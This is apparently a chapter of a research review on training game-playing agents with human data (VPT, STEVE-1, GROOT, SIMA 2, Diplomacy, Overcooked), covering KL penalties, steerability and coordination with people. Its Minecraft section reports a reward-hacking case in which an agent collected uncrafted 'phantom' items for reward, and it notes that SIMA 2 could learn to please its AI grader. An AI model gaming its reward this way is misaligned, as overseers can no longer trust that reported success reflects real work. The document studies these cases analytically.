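AlphaStar had an input, z, that described the units and buildings of a whole game and that someone might use to direct the agent. A person who wanted to see flying units could supply a z from a game that featured them. Vinyals and colleagues did something similar when they trained 17 test opponents with z fixed to chosen strategies, including early flying units. But they left z out when AlphaStar played on Battle.net, and their ablation measured how much z helped the agent win, not how closely the agent followed it. Even if the agent followed z perfectly,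 a person could not use it to tell the agent to retreat or to leave a particular base alone, because z has no entry for such orders.

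## Minecraft experiments with cloned human video

The AlphaStar team could clone players directly because StarCraft's replay files store every action, but videos of people playing Minecraft show only the screen. Baker and colleagues built VPT to learn from such videos, then trained the cloned policy further by reinforcement learning, with and without a KL penalty. AlphaStar's ablation gave only a rating for each version of the agent, while the Minecraft results also show which skills each version learned.

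In Minecraft, a player explores a randomly generated world made of blocks, and each tool gives access to the next material. Hitting a tree yields logs, which the player turns into planks, sticks and a crafting table. At the table, the player makes a wooden pickaxe and uses it to mine cobblestone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The player can then mine iron with the stone pickaxe, smelt it in the furnace, make an iron pickaxe and dig for diamonds.

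VPT played with a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions a second, and it had to drag items around menus to craft anything. Even an agent facing a tree needs 60 attack actions in a row to get one log. An agent that attacked at random half the time would have a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of doing this, or about one in a billion billion.

### Inferring the keys from the video

The first step was to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers a player's action from the video before and after it. VPT's model takes 128 frames at a time, a little over six seconds of play. If the whole view swings left between two frames, the player almost certainly moved the mouse left. A policy has to predict that movement in advance, which requires predicting what the player intends. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy.

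Contractors supplied the labelled examples by playing while a program recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. The best model, trained on 1,962 hours of this play, predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement on play it had not seen. Later tests suggested that 100 hours would have been nearly as useful for training a policy.

A web search produced about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video, but many clips showed the player's face, a channel logo or a different game mode. The team trained a classifier on 8,800 labelled images to remove these clips, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled the remaining video, and the team cloned a policy from it that they call the foundation model.

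People press nothing and keep the mouse still in 35% of frames, for instance while they wait for something in the game to finish. Early clones did this far more, often in over 95% of frames, so at this stage the team deleted idle frames from the training data. This improved crafting, but it means that even the original clone was not meant to copy human play completely.

Without any reinforcement learning, the foundation model could chop trees, hunt animals, swim, and climb by jumping and placing blocks under itself. In an hour of play it made 0.19 crafting tables on average, while the human contractors made 5.44. Smaller clones began to make crafting tables only after training on more than 5,000 hours of video.

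### Narrowing the prior

Baker and colleagues trained the foundation model further on two narrower datasets. One contained about 3,000 hours of video from the first five minutes of new games, which they found by searching for phrases such as "new world" in the descriptions. This produced the early-game model, which made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model but showed no new skills. The other dataset contained about 420 hours of contractors building a simple house. Training on it increased the number of crafting tables 213-fold, and the model began making wooden and stone tools.

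The team used the early-game model as the starting point for the main reinforcement learning experiments. In preliminary runs, the house-building model earned reward faster at first, but the early-game model did better after 800,000 episodes and showed signs of smelting iron. A clone's initial skill also poorly predicted its later performance when the team compared model sizes. The smallest of three clones performed best in the game before further training, but the largest performed best after training on the house data.

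### Reinforcement learning from three starting points

The agent's task was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game. It earned reward for each useful item along the way, up to a limit for most items. Collecting the full quantity of everything up to an iron pickaxe was worth 24 points, and three diamonds and a diamond pickaxe added another 16. The main runs lasted about 1.3 million episodes and gave these results:

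| Starting point | Reward | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Almost none | Occasional sticks from breaking leaves |
| Foundation model, with KL penalty | About 13 | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model, with KL penalty | 25 | Everything, including a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Early-game model, no KL penalty | Low | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

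Contractors with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found a diamond in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found a diamond in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. It matched or beat the contractors until the last step: after finding a diamond, contractors made the pickaxe about four-fifths of the time, and the agent roughly one time in eight.

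Baker and colleagues could do only one training run for each version. The differences between the results (almost zero, 13 and 25) are probably too large to be due to chance, but the exact figures might change if someone repeated the experiment.

### Why skills can vanish before they earn reward

Without the KL penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes. By then the agent had learned to obtain four items, all of which the early-game model could obtain before reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues think the likely cause is catastrophic forgetting of the later skills.

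The cloned policy rarely makes a wooden pickaxe, but it was trained on video of people putting down a crafting table, opening it and arranging the sticks and planks. At first, reinforcement learning rewards the agent almost entirely for gathering logs and making planks. Since the agent isn't yet making pickaxes, no reward corrects an update that damages what it learned about them.

A small loss can then become permanent. Suppose the original clone would make a pickaxe in one episode out of 300. Each update drew on a little over 300 episodes, so the agent would have about one success per update to learn from. If forgetting reduced the chance to one in 300,000, the agent would make only about four pickaxes in the whole run.

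The penalty can't directly protect skills for situations the agent hasn't reached, but it may protect them indirectly by limiting how much the shared weights change. It may also keep the agent doing what people usually do next, such as placing a new crafting table, which leads it to situations where those skills are useful.

Catastrophic forgetting is a reasonable explanation of the stall, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A more direct test would be to give a partly trained agent a furnace, fuel and iron ore, and see whether it could still smelt. The runs also differed in learning rate. Without the penalty, the agent did not learn to collect logs at the usual rate, so the team tried five rates and chose one about a seventh of the usual. They suspect that the penalty had made larger updates safe.

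The penalty also replaced the usual exploration bonus, which rewards an agent for acting randomly. When the agent estimates the same value for all its actions, the penalty makes it act like the cloned player instead of at random. The published settings suggest that the version without the penalty had no exploration bonus either, so it may have stalled partly because it explored less.

The penalty also weakened during training. Baker and colleagues found that a large coefficient stopped the agent from optimising the reward, while a small one did not protect its skills. They therefore started at 0.2 and reduced the coefficient by 0.05% after each of roughly 4,000 updates, to about 0.027 by the end. The coefficient was still at about 86% of its initial value when the other run stalled, so the experiment supports using a strong penalty early in training. It doesn't show that human habits would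 last through much longer training, and the team chose a shrinking penalty so that the agent could eventually abandon those habits if the reward required it.

Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) provide some independent support for the penalty in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*. Their agent, DECKARD, uses a language model to plan which items to collect and builds on VPT's house-building model. They froze most of VPT and trained small added modules, called adapters, with about 2% as many parameters as the full model. They report that the penalty was still important, although they give no results without it. Each set of adapters learned to collect only one kind of item, so the penalty probably did more than preserve skills needed much later in the game.

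### When a broad prior was not enough

Human habits can help an agent when short-term rewards are misleading. Once an agent has made a wooden pickaxe, it can get cobblestone fastest by digging straight down and leaving the crafting table behind. But it will need a table again to make a stone pickaxe, so it does better to pick the table up first. Human players know this, but an agent that has never made a stone pickaxe hasn't learned that keeping the table is useful.

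*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, describes a case from the VPT project where this help failed. If a player clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared in the inventory without being crafted. The item was useless, but the program still gave a reward for it. The agent that started from the foundation model learned to collect these phantom items, so it could get the reward for a crafting table without having a table on which to make a pickaxe.

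The agent that started from the early-game model avoided this trap. The researchers hypothesize that its narrower training made it more likely to craft basic items properly. Once an agent can reliably use real tools to reach iron and diamonds, phantom items are not worthwhile because they block the larger rewards. On this account, the human prior only had to keep the agent crafting properly until it discovered those rewards.

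The story doesn't fully match the published results. Dharna and colleagues say the researchers blamed the loophole for the foundation-model agent's failure to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. But the original paper reports that this agent got as far as iron ore, which it could not have mined without a real pickaxe. The anecdote may refer to a different run. The original paper also says the agent got no further because the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt iron, even when it had the materials. The case is good evidence that a human prior doesn't reliably prevent an agent from exploiting its reward, but weaker evidence about why the early-game model did better.

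### Diamonds without human data

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) showed in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that an agent can learn to find diamonds in Minecraft without any human data, even though VPT's agent learned almost nothing from scratch. Their agent, DreamerV3, learns a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and practises on the model's predictions as well as acting in the game. Every DreamerV3 agent they trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps.

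DreamerV3 played an easier version of Minecraft than VPT did. Nottingham and colleagues list 25 possible actions for DreamerV3, while VPT chose from 8,461 combinations of keys and 121 mouse movements. DreamerV3's crafting was automatic, so it did not have to drag items around menus. Its designers also used a setting that made blocks easier to break, because an agent that chooses its actions at random is unlikely to hold down a key for long. This setting removes much of what made VPT's first log so hard to get.

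Several other algorithms in the DreamerV3 study also started from scratch and got as far as an iron pickaxe, although none found a diamond. VPT's from-scratch agent could not reliably collect logs. The simpler game interface in the DreamerV3 study therefore probably explains much of the difference, and DreamerV3's world model probably explains the last step to diamonds.

The results also measure different things. DreamerV3's result counts an agent as successful if it finds a diamond at any point in training, which lasts at least 2,700 episodes of up to 30 minutes each. VPT's figure of almost 20% is the share of ten-minute episodes in which the trained agent found one. Hafner and colleagues also compare DreamerV3's use of one graphics processor for nine days with VPT's use of 720 for the same period. But the 720 processors trained VPT's foundation model, which learned from all kinds of play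 and could serve as a starting point for other tasks. VPT's reinforcement learning took a further six days on 80 graphics processors and more than 56,000 central processors.

DreamerV3 thus shows that finding diamonds does not require human data, but it does not show whether an agent could learn to find them from scratch with VPT's controls.

### Learning only from recordings

Dreamer 4, a later agent in the same series, returned to human data and mouse-and-keyboard control. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of contractor recordings from the VPT project, with no practice in the real game. They first trained a world model on the recordings, then cloned a policy from the same recordings, and finally improved the policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

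Throughout that last stage, a KL penalty kept the policy close to a frozen copy of the clone. There is an additional reason for such a penalty here, because the world model was trained on recordings of people playing Minecraft and its predictions may be unreliable when the agent does things that people never do. The team's published comparison doesn't include an agent trained without the penalty.

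In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. Reinforcement learning inside the world model made the agent succeed more often than the clone and reach each item faster. It helped most with the hardest items, for which recordings of success are likely to be rarest.

Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 substantially outperforms VPT's offline agent with a hundredth of the data. The VPT agent in that comparison is a clone without any reinforcement learning, not the agent that found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes. The hundredth is also relative to all 270,000 hours of video that the VPT team found. Dreamer 4 used about a twenty-eighth as much video as the 70,000 hours that remained after filtering.

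The Dreamer 4 experiments weaken one of VPT's conclusions. Baker and colleagues argued that labelled play is much more useful for training an inverse dynamics model than for cloning directly. Dreamer 4's team cloned a policy directly from relevant parts of the contractor recordings, and it did better than VPT's clone of web video. Better methods and a careful choice of recordings can evidently make up for having much less video.

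The main differences between the three diamond results are as follows:

| | VPT with reinforcement learning | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | About 70,000 hours of video, plus 1,962 labelled hours | None | 2,541 labelled hours |
| Practice in the real game | More than 200,000 hours | About 1,400 hours | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | 25 actions, automatic crafting | Mouse and keyboard |
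| Length of episode | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Diamonds | Almost 20% of episodes | Every agent, at least once in training | 0.7% of episodes |

Dreamer 4 was also given a fixed sequence of tasks leading to diamonds during the test, whereas VPT had to choose what to do next. We can't attribute the differences in the last row to human data alone, because almost everything else changed too. The best evidence of what the human prior contributed is still the comparison within the VPT project, where the agents had the same game, controls and reward.

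### Success is not a measure of human-likeness

None of these studies measures how human the final agent's behaviour is. They count items and rewards, which, like AlphaStar's Elo ratings, measure only how well the agent plays. Baker and colleagues used recordings of contractors trying to make a diamond pickaxe to work out how often and how quickly people succeed. They could also have compared these recordings with the agent's play to see whether it took similar routes or divided its time similarly.

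Performance in the game is a poor substitute for such a comparison. While the foundation model trained on web video, its predictions of the contractors' actions began to get worse after seven of the 30 passes through the data, but it did not play noticeably worse.

After reinforcement learning, the best agent explored caves, dug in efficient patterns, returned to crafting tables it had placed and burned old wooden pickaxes as fuel. Human players may well do all of this, but the team did not test whether the agent had kept these habits from the videos or discovered them through reward.

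## Tests of directing agents trained on recorded play

VPT's best agent could find diamonds, but a player could not ask it to collect flowers instead. Its only input was what it had seen on the screen, and Baker and colleagues admit that "we cannot ask the model to perform specific tasks". To direct a cloned agent, researchers have to give the policy another input, so that it becomes π(a | s, g), where g is a goal that a person supplies. AlphaStar's z was an input of this kind. Data for training such a policy is hard to find because recordings of play rarely come with a description of what the player was trying to do.

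### Captions from players' commentary

People who post Minecraft videos often talk as they play, and about 17,000 hours of VPT's video had closed captions. In a preliminary experiment, Baker and colleagues split the captioned video into 30-second chunks and turned the captions around each chunk into a list of 4,096 numbers. They then continued training the policy by behavioural cloning, giving it the list with every frame of the chunk. If players who talk about chopping wood tend to walk up to trees, the policy can learn the connection.

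The team tested each of seven sentences, such as "I'm going to collect seeds", in 1,000 five-minute games. The agent collected more seeds, wood or dirt when the sentence mentioned them, and it travelled further when the sentence was about exploring or finding water. But the team could not get it to gather flowers or hunt animals, and asking for a house had no convincing effect. When the text asked for a wooden pickaxe and the agent had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one instead. Baker and colleagues call the model "weakly steerable" and say it is not steerable enough to be of practical use.

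In the pickaxe test, the prior learned from human play made the agent harder to direct. Players with those materials nearly always make the better tool, so the agent had learned to do the same regardless of the text instructions. The captions were also a poor source of instructions, because players only sometimes say what they are about to do.

### Using the outcome as the instruction

In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) avoided the need for descriptions by using hindsight relabelling. If a recording shows a player wandering about and then chopping down a tree, the program picks the moment when the tree breaks and labels the steps before it as if that moment had been the goal. The cloned policy then learns which actions lead to which outcomes. The goals were between 15 and 200 steps ahead, or at most ten seconds of play.

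The team represented each goal with MineCLIP, a network that converts Minecraft videos and text into lists of numbers, or codes. A clip and a text that match have similar codes. In training, the goal was the code for 16 frames of the recording, less than a second. After training, a user can supply a short clip or a written instruction, which a small additional network converts into the code of a suitable clip. The team started from VPT, and the additional computing cost about $60.

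Even then, the agent often ignored the goal and played as usual. Lifshitz and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from image generation called classifier-free guidance. The policy computes a score for each action twice, with the goal and without it, and combines them:

score = (1 + λ) · (score with the goal) − λ · (score without the goal).

Suppose the agent can either dig or walk. Without a goal, it digs 10% of the time, and a goal that shows digging raises this only to 20%. With λ = 6, the formula raises the probability of digging to 97% by exaggerating the difference the goal makes and subtracting the agent's usual habits. With the best values of λ, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as with λ = 0. Performance fell when λ exceeded about 7, perhaps because the agent still needs some of its usual habits to play competently.

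The main tests covered 11 simple tasks, such as digging, swimming and breaking leaves, with ten games of two and a half minutes for each prompt. With suitable text prompts, STEVE-1 collected 4.4 times as much wood and 8.1 times as many seeds as the captioned VPT model, in half the time. Wording greatly affected the results, with "get dirt" producing 9.2 blocks on average and a string of five phrases about dirt and digging producing 26.7.

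STEVE-1 also collected less of an item than ordinary VPT did when the prompt asked for something unrelated. This is better evidence of steerability than the larger amounts it collected when prompted for an item, because an agent that had only become better at collecting would have collected more of everything. The steering was still imprecise, and when prompted with a clip of someone punching a cow, the agent might punch the nearest animal instead.

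Longer tasks required a person to do the planning. When Lifshitz and colleagues asked STEVE-1 directly for a tower or wooden planks, it almost never succeeded. When they first gave it a clip of someone gathering dirt or wood, then switched halfway through the game to a clip of the final task, it built a tower in 50% of games and made planks in 70%. They say that STEVE-1 robustly completes 12 of 13 tasks, but the 13 include these two, so its success rate on at least one of the 12 was 70% or less.

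### Using a video as the instruction

A clip lasting less than a second can show a finished tower but not how to build one. *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces an agent that takes a longer video as its instruction. During training, an encoder network encodes a whole segment of recorded play as a compressed goal. A policy network learns to predict the player's actions in the same segment from that goal and the frames so far. After training, a person can give the encoder a video from one Minecraft world and have the policy do something similar in another.

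The encoder could pass on details that are useless outside the original segment. To discourage this, training includes a KL term that penalises differences between the goal and what a network would infer from only the earlier frames. This term is separate from the KL penalty that keeps a policy close to human play. GROOT collected about twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood when trained with the goal term as without it, but was no better at using a bow.

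Cai and colleagues compared GROOT with STEVE-1, several versions of VPT and three experienced players on 30 tasks. Ten other players judged videos in pairs rather than against a fixed threshold, so an agent that placed two of the three blocks for a snow golem beat one that placed none. The reference videos were recorded in a different type of landscape from the tests. GROOT rated 150 Elo points above the next-best agent, equivalent to winning about 70% of comparisons between the two, but far below the human players. Its advantage was largest in building and using tools, where the order of steps matters, and it completed the snow golem in 60% of attempts. STEVE-1 was better at crafting.

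The researchers also used two 128-frame videos to direct GROOT towards diamonds, one of digging down and one of mining horizontally. GROOT found diamonds in four of 25 attempts. STEVE-1 found none in 25, because it did not stay at the right depth and got stuck in the unbreakable rock at the bottom of the world. GROOT evidently followed the second video for thousands of steps, much longer than the video lasted, but people had chosen the strategy and decided when to switch videos.

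GROOT brings the recorded-play approach close to in-context imitation. Its policy has the same form as the sphere agent's, π(a | s, d), with a video as the demonstration d. The main difference is that GROOT's video comes from another world, so it can show a kind of activity but not a hidden fact about the agent's surroundings, such as the order of the spheres in the current episode.

The sphere agent learned to follow because following earned it reward, whereas GROOT learned to follow because the video helped it predict a player's actions. GROOT's encoder was not trained on what people would mean by a video. If a player in the video chops a birch tree beside a river, the person giving the instruction may care about the wood, the birch or the river. Cai and colleagues report that GROOT is sensitive to the choice of reference video.

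### Instructions recorded before the action

Google DeepMind (2024) trained an agent called SIMA to follow typed instructions in everyday language across many different games. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a successor built on Gemini, Google's family of language models. The team still relied mainly on recorded human play, but for some of it, one person watched the screen and gave instructions while another carried them out. These recordings therefore contain instructions that caused the actions, which was not guaranteed with VPT's captions or STEVE-1's relabelled outcomes.

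Gemini's knowledge of language lets SIMA 2 interpret instructions that never appeared in the recordings. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it went to the red one, and it could also follow instructions given as emojis or as sketches drawn on the screen. But this knowledge was not enough to play the games. Without training on games, the small Gemini model underlying SIMA 2 succeeded in 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks, and a larger Gemini model in 7.0%.

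The tests were stricter than counting collected items. Some required the agent to stop acting once it had finished, and others gave it a series of instructions and counted a success only if it completed all of them. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and came close to experienced players who had the same time limits. In Minecraft, which it had not trained on, it could complete tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for the first SIMA. Most of these tasks were short, some with limits of only three seconds, and the SIMA Team acknowledge that long tasks and the agent's short memory remain problems.

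### Direction after reinforcement learning

Long reinforcement learning could make any of these agents stop responding to instructions, just as it can erase other human habits. Neither VPT nor GROOT tested this. The agent that VPT trained with reinforcement learning had no instruction input, and GROOT didn't use reinforcement learning.

STEVE-1 partly tests whether an agent can still be made steerable after reinforcement learning. Lifshitz and colleagues trained it from four starting points: a random network, VPT's foundation model, the early-game model, and the agent that VPT's team had trained from the foundation model by reinforcement learning. The last generally worked best, so around 1.3 million episodes of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty had not made the agent impossible to direct. But it learned to follow prompts only afterwards, so the comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement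 learning would destroy steerability that an agent already had. The comparison also relied on a few measures such as wood collected, which VPT's reward had encouraged, and its results may not extend to activities that the reward had ignored.

SIMA 2 could already follow instructions when its reinforcement learning began. In this phase, it received reward for completing an instructed task or answering a question correctly, and some tasks gave extra reward for being controllable. An agent has every reason to keep following instructions under these conditions. The main text does not compare its success in the games before and after this phase, but it does compare scores on language tests:

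| Test | Change from original Gemini model after supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The SIMA Team call the losses minor, which understates a drop of a quarter in mathematics. Still, most of the loss in science and mathematics came before reinforcement learning, and the mathematics score partly recovered during it. These figures measure what the agent retained of Gemini's abilities, not whether it still followed instructions in a game.

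The team did measure instruction-following before and after a later phase, in which SIMA 2 learned from its own attempts. They placed it in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not trained on, and gave it a fixed set of instructions, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. A Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. At first, it reached the passing score of 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds, it passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced players.

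However, the same Gemini model provided the reward and the final scores. An agent can learn to do what Gemini scores highly without getting better at the task, much as one of VPT's agents learned to collect phantom items. The researchers had adjusted Gemini's instructions so that its judgments agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

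In a second ASKA experiment, Gemini chose the practice tasks as well as scoring them, but the test afterwards depended less on its judgement because people directed the agent through the game. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour, so it was clearly still following human instructions after practising on tasks set by a machine. In another experiment, practice in computer-generated city scenes also improved its scores on most tasks in natural landscapes where it had not practised, though Gemini again did the scoring. The main text includes no repeat of the original tests in the older games, so the agent may have become easier to direct in ASKA while forgetting how to follow instructions elsewhere.

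All of this practice rewarded the agent for doing what it was told. The harder case is an agent that receives the same reward whether or not it follows the instruction. The earlier formula for training with a KL penalty gives a prediction if the reference policy also receives the instruction:

π(a | s, g) ∝ π_h(a | s, g) · exp(Q(s, a)/β).

Suppose the cloned policy chooses A 90% of the time when told to do A, and B 90% of the time when told to do B. If B is worth 1 more than A whatever the instruction, then at β = 0.1 the trained agent chooses B more than 99.9% of the time under either instruction. If A and B are worth the same, the trained agent follows the instructions as often as the cloned policy does. In the sphere game, such an agent might still go anticlockwise on request, but it would almost never pause on request if pausing lost it enough points.

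None of these projects tested whether steerability learned from recorded play survives long reinforcement learning for another goal. Researchers could test this by training STEVE-1 to collect diamonds while giving it varied prompts that do not affect its reward, and repeating the 11 original tasks at intervals.

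## Self-play with and without human data, tested with people

The best-known case for doing without human data is the board game Go. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) recounts that DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from human games, then improved through reinforcement learning and tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves. AlphaGo beat a human champion in 2015. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and could beat AlphaGo. This shows that a program can reach AlphaGo's strength without human games, but because AlphaGo Zero was also a later design, we can't infer from its wins how much those games had helped AlphaGo.

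Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that well-designed self-play in such games converges to a minimax equilibrium, a strategy that does as well as possible against the toughest opponent it could face. In a balanced game, a player who follows this strategy won't lose on average to anyone, so the agent needs no information about how people play.

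This guarantee does not hold when players have to cooperate. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) give two small examples in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive one, the agent picks a branch it expects to be worth 3 points, and a mistake by the person raises its score to 7. In the cooperative one, where both players receive the same score, the agent picks the branch that leads to 8 points if the person plays perfectly, but the person makes a mistake and they both get 1, the lowest possible score.

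### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy allows a direct comparison of the two situations because two or seven people can play it under almost the same rules. Players move units around a map of Europe and try to control a majority of its 34 supply centres. All players reveal their orders at once. A unit can support an attack by another unit, including another player's, but the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version that researchers use, players cannot talk, so they must infer from each other's moves who is willing to cooperate.

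Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, used no human data to train their agent, DORA, for both versions of the game. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, and earlier projects used human games to find sensible ones. DORA instead starts from a few promising actions, randomly changes the orders of neighbouring units, and keeps any change that would do better against the other players' likely moves.

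In the two-player version, self-play without human data was enough to beat top players. DORA averaged 87% against them in 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck, even though they could practise against it as much as they liked. However, an agent trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of games against it.

In a seven-player game, equally good players would score 14.3% each. One DORA playing six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, scored 11%, while one SearchBot playing six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORA was therefore very strong among its own copies but slightly below average among agents that played more like people.

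The same thing happened between two agents trained without human data. The team trained DORA a second time from a different random starting point, and the two versions scored only 7.5% and 3.2% when each played against six copies of the other. They had apparently learned incompatible ways of cooperating.

### How self-play settles on a convention

Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both earn 1 if their choices match and nothing if they don't. If the partner chooses left with probability p, then left earns p on average and right earns 1 − p. In self-play the partner is a copy of the agent, so as soon as chance tips the agent slightly towards right, right earns more and training pushes the agent further that way. About half the training runs will end with both copies choosing left and half with both choosing right, and every run earns the maximum.

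If people choose left 90% of the time, an agent that has settled on right earns only 0.1 per game with them on average. More self-play can't correct this, because the agent already gets a perfect score with its copies. In a game with ten independent choices like this, only one run in 1,024 would match the usual human choice on all ten.

A KL penalty towards a human-trained policy can determine which convention an agent learns. Suppose the human-trained policy chooses left 90% of the time, the penalty is KL(π ‖ π_human) with weight β = 0.1, and the agent repeatedly switches to the policy with the best penalised return against a copy of its current policy. An agent that initially chooses left more than about 36% of the time will settle on left, and one that starts below this will settle on right. A weak penalty is therefore enough to lead an agent that starts near 50% to the human convention,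 but it may not change an agent that already has a different one.

In this simple game, starting the agent from human play would work without any penalty, because an agent that starts out choosing left 90% of the time plays with copies of itself that do the same. Diplomacy is harder because the copies can drift away from human play together. A move that would fail among people still earns reward if all the copies have learned to expect it.

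### Diplodocus in a human tournament

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called Diplodocus with a KL penalty for departing from a clone of human play. The agent also uses this penalty when it plans its moves during a game. While planning, it assumes that the players, itself included, have penalties of various strengths, so that some stay closer to human habits than others. It then chooses its own move with a very weak penalty. The human data therefore mainly gives Diplodocus a model of other people and restricts its own moves very little, except on the first turn, when it uses a stronger penalty to make its openings more varied and human-like.

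The team tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew an agent was playing but not which player it was, and the organisers paid them by the hour to discourage cheating. The other two agents were DORA and BRBot, which had learned the best response to clones of human players with no penalty for departing from human play itself. Each agent played 50 games.

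The table compares different uses of human data. In the bot tests, each agent played among a varied population of other Diplomacy agents. The tournament ranks cover the 43 participants who played at least five games, including the four agents.

| Agent | Use of human data | Score among bots | Score among people | Tournament rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32nd |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | Not entered | – |
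| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, and a fixed source of candidate moves in training | 20% | Not entered | – |
| BRBot | Cloned opponents in training | 18% | 23% | 6th |
| Diplodocus-Low | KL penalty throughout | 29% | 26% | 3rd |
| Diplodocus-High | KL penalty throughout | 28% | 27% | 1st |

In games among bots, starting training from human data added little by itself, but the agents that kept using human data throughout training did much better. This resembles the result of AlphaStar's ablation, although the Diplomacy agents also differed in how they searched for moves.

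The tournament scores have standard errors of three or four percentage points. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is almost three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The four-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot could easily be chance, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. They also say the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The tournament is thus better evidence that human data helps than that a KL penalty is the best way to use it. DORA's 13% is also close to an average score, so it could still compete with people despite the disadvantage of its conventions.

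Three expert players judged the agents' moves without knowing which agent had made them. All three thought one of the Diplodocus versions was the strongest, and all three said they would most like to cooperate with a Diplodocus version.

The project also measured directly whether the human prior persisted, which the StarCraft and Minecraft projects did not. At different points in training, the team checked how often each agent's most likely order matched the one a person had chosen in about 630 games kept out of the training data. DNVI started from human play, but its predictions got worse as training went on. Diplodocus-High kept predicting people well while its score improved. This is good evidence that a penalty can preserve a human prior that reinforcement learning would otherwise erode, at least for the length of these runs.

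### Human partners in Overcooked

Overcooked is a cooperative game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. In the simplified version that Carroll and colleagues built, the players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained clones to imitate the players. They then trained an agent to get a high score when cooking with a clone, so it learned to work with a partner that acted roughly like a person rather than to imitate one.

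The researchers recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of three agents. One had trained with copies of itself, one in a population of agents that learned together, and one with the human clone. The agent trained with the clone scored better than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. The overall difference was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. The researchers suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which a clone can't do.

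One kitchen, the Coordination Ring, has a circular corridor. Self-play agents usually acted as if both players would move in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, throughout a given part of the job. People had no such preference, so the two players often collided and kept colliding until the person gave way. The agent trained with a clone tended to adapt to the person's route when it carried onions. A habit of going one way round did no harm in the sphere game, but in this kitchen it becomes a problem as soon as the partner has a different one.

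However, Carroll and colleagues note that training with a clone might have helped simply because a clone behaves less predictably than a self-play partner and so exposes the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because training in a population had not solved the problem. But agents that learn together in a population tend to become alike, so population training was a weak test of whether variety helps.

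Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested variety more thoroughly. They trained 32 self-play agents separately so that each could develop its own conventions, and saved untrained, half-trained and fully trained copies of each. They then trained a new agent to cook with all 96 copies, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. The copies' weights stayed fixed, so the new agent had to learn to recognise and adapt to many different habits and levels of skill.

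In a study with 114 people, each of whom played with agents from every training method, Fictitious Co-Play scored higher than self-play, population training and training with a human clone. People also preferred it as a partner. Its performance depended on including less skilled partners in training. In simulation with a human clone, the full method delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had trained only with fully trained partners. With a partner that acted at random, the full method delivered 8.6, compared with 1.0.

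This result shows that an agent doesn't need human data to cooperate well with people in Overcooked, but human data might still help. The rival agent trained with only one kind of partner, a human clone that had learned from half of the five recorded games per kitchen, while the other agent trained with 96 varied partners. A fairer test would add human clones to the varied pool, as Carroll and colleagues had suggested. The project also used some human data, because performance with a human clone was one of the tests that guided the choice of agents for the study with people.

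Later work supports the emphasis on variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test of four agents with 25 people in the Coordination Ring. Only the agent trained on a deliberately wide range of conventions scored better with people than an expert human partner did, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

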